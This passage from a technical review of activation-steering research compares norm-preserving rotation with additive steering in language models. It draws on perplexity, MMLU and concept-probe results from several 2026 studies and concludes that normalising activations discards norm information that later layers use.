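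The match between raw and normalised probes is less informative than it looks, because a probe whose boundary passes through the origin predicts from the sign of w·x, which does not depend on the norm of x. Even with a constant term, normalising changes little if norms vary by only 8%. Gemma is a harder test because its norms vary by about half their mean. Its raw and normalised probes also matched, although both were less accurate.

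The norm-only probes test the question more directly, but only for yes-or-no labels, so they do not show whether the norm reflects how strongly a text expresses a sentiment. A linear probe on a single number is also a cutoff, so it would miss a concept that made some norms unusually large and others unusually small.

### Steering to the same angle with different norms

Aparin and Gaintseva then compared six ways of steering with the same concept direction, estimated from 256 pairs.

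| Method | What is equal for every token | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | Added vector | Changes |
| Addition with rescaling | Added vector | Preserved |
| Matched addition | Final cosine with μ | Changes |
| Rotation to a fixed cosine | Final cosine with μ | Preserved |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | Angle turned | Preserved |
| Scaled rotation | Final cosine with μ | Multiplied by β |

Matched addition chooses a different λ for each token, so that every activation reaches the same cosine γ with μ. The perpendicular part stays at r sin θ, so the part along μ must become γ/√(1 − γ²) times as long as that. Subtracting the existing r cos θ gives

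λ = r [γ sin θ/√(1 − γ²) − cos θ].

Matched addition and rotation to a fixed cosine therefore produce the same direction and differ only in norm. The paper calls the rotation "Spherical Steering", but it lacks the gate used by You and colleagues, so these experiments do not test their full method.

Aparin and Gaintseva measured damage to the model by its perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity ratio of 2 means that the steered model assigns the actual next token half the probability that the unsteered model does, on a geometric average. They also measured accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

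At low values of γ, matched addition and rotation performed similarly. At high values, where restoring the norm was supposed to help, it was harmful. Matched addition had much lower perplexity than rotation and usually kept more MMLU accuracy, with about the same average effect on the target concept.

Plain addition and addition with rescaling also produce the same direction and differ only in norm, but their results stayed close at every strength. So the norm matters much more for some patterns of steering than for others. Rotation by a fixed angle caused far more damage at high strength than addition with rescaling, although both preserve the norm. This may be because adding a fixed vector hardly turns a very long activation, such as the first token's, while rotation turns every activation by the same angle.

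### A norm 20% larger

Scaled rotation is the cleanest test because it keeps the final direction fixed and multiplies the norm by a chosen factor β. The task figures are percentage-point changes from the unsteered model.

| Final cosine γ | Perplexity ratio, β = 1 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
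| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, increasing the norm by 20% (β = 1.2) reduced perplexity about 1.8-fold, and this was the best of the four β values tested in all 70 comparisons. But at this steering strength, perplexity is 83.5 times the baseline, and the model no longer produces usable text.

The larger norm helps less in practice. Raising γ from 0.3 to 0.5 added less than one point to the task score at β = 1 and more than quadrupled perplexity, so most users would stop near 0.3, where the norm made almost no difference. The larger norm helped modestly at γ = 0.5 and became important only at a strength too high to be practical. The best β at high strength may be above 1.2, since that was the largest value tested.

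Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a larger norm gives the activation more capacity to represent the concept alongside the rest of the context. But the next sub-layer normalises its input, so it computes on the same vector whatever β is. The difference must arise when the network adds new updates to the residual stream.

Let h be the steered activation and f(h) the next sub-layer's output, which depends only on the direction of h. Scaling h by β gives

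βh + f(h) = β[h + f(h)/β].

The same step applies to every later sub-layer, and the final normalisation removes the factor β. Apart from the effect of the small constant in RMSNorm, making the steered activation 20% longer is therefore equivalent to shrinking every later update for that token to 83% of its size. Later layers may respond badly to a direction that rarely occurs in normal use, and smaller updates would then limit the damage. This would explain why the norm matters most under extreme steering, but the experiments do not test it.

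### The two papers compared

Aparin and Gaintseva's results make it unlikely that norm preservation explains the gains that You and colleagues reported. At the same angle, preserving the norm did not consistently improve performance on the target task, and it increased the damage at high steering strength. Both groups agree that the tested concepts lie mainly in the direction of the activations.

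The source of the 14-point lead on TruthfulQA is less clear. The gate can't explain all of it, because ungated rotation also beat addition on Qwen. Aparin and Gaintseva got the highest task scores by rotating every token to the same cosine. Ungated Spherical Steering nearly does this when activations start about 90° from μ. Addition turns longer activations less, but norms of generated tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct vary by only 12.5%. If addition turned a typical perpendicular activation by 45°, this variation would spread the final angles by only about 4°. Differences in starting angle, in the strength chosen for each method or in the steering of prompt tokens may have mattered more. Applying the same gate to addition and rotation, at the same angle for every token, would separate these explanations.

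The path along the sphere also affects perplexity. Aparin and Gaintseva kept the norm and the cosine with μ fixed but tilted the rest of the activation by about 11° out of its original plane, which raised perplexity by 22% to 23% on average. Tilts towards principal components did more harm than random ones. This supports leaving the direction of the perpendicular part unchanged by default, but it doesn't rule out better paths, because they tried only a few kinds of tilt. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that also preserves the norm but searches for a path off the great circle with fewer side effects.

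### Tests since June 2026

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods of controlling two Gemma 2 models, including Spherical Steering. The task was to make the model mention a given concept while answering ordinary instructions, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept appeared. These are the average gains on 50 concepts with English prompts:

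| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical Steering | 0.083 | 0.031 |
| Adding the mean difference | 0.314 | 0.457 |
| Adding a difference from random labels | 0.001 | 0.034 |
| Prompting | 0.957 | 1.084 |

On the larger model, Spherical Steering did no better than the random control. The method clearly failed as configured, but rotation itself is probably not the cause. Yang and colleagues varied the maximum strength but kept κ at 20 and the threshold at 0.1, so the gate opened only for cosines below −0.005. At 0.6, the strength they selected for the larger model, an activation with a cosine of −0.1 would turn by about 55°. Turning most tokens that far should visibly change the text, yet fluency fell by only 0.07 on a two-point scale, so the gate was probably closed for most tokens. Such a gate may suit a task in which some activations lean towards a wrong answer, but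 not one that adds a new concept to neutral text.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) checked in *Steering Geometry* whether steering preserves the relations between 20 human values. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, these values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other. For each value, the researchers averaged the change steering made to the activations, then compared the cosines between these average changes with the theory's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.46 for addition and 0.40 for Spherical Steering in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.24 and 0.20 in the instruction-tuned version.

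With only 190 pairs of values, these gaps are too small to establish that addition is better. A small disadvantage for rotation would still make sense, because addition changes each activation only along the concept direction, while rotation also removes part of the existing activation. For example, rotating a perpendicular activation by 45° removes 29% of it.

Neither of these later studies varied the norm at a fixed angle, so they do not replicate Aparin and Gaintseva's main result.

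### What normalising discards

An earlier experiment changed activations without using a concept direction. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) perturbed either the angle or the norm of every token's activation in layers 8 to 15, matching the two by Euclidean distance. For the smallest changes, changing the angle increased the language-modelling loss 42.9 times as much as changing the norm. For large changes, the ratio fell to about 1.7.

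Normalisation layers make a large ratio unsurprising. But on a syntax test, in which the model has to rank a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one, changing the norm hurt performance more than changing the angle did. The model therefore uses the norm for something, even though norm-only probes could not detect sentiment, toxicity or truthfulness.

Ordinary changes in the input can also affect direction much more than norm. *Latent Undertow* (2026) replaced one letter of a word with its neighbour on the keyboard and measured the activation at that token in three models. The activation turned by 43° to 56° on average, while its norm stayed about the same. Steering an activation that starts perpendicular to the steering direction to a cosine of 0.7 turns it by a similar angle, about 44°. So the size of a rotation is a poor guide to the damage it causes. A typo turns one token in a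 direction that depends on the word, whereas steering turns every token towards the same direction.

Normalising activations loses almost no information needed to estimate or detect concepts like those tested. However, it discards the norm, which affects how much the updates added by later layers change an activation's direction. A researcher who puts a normalised activation back into the model therefore has to choose a norm for it, and the original norm is a sensible default for mild steering.
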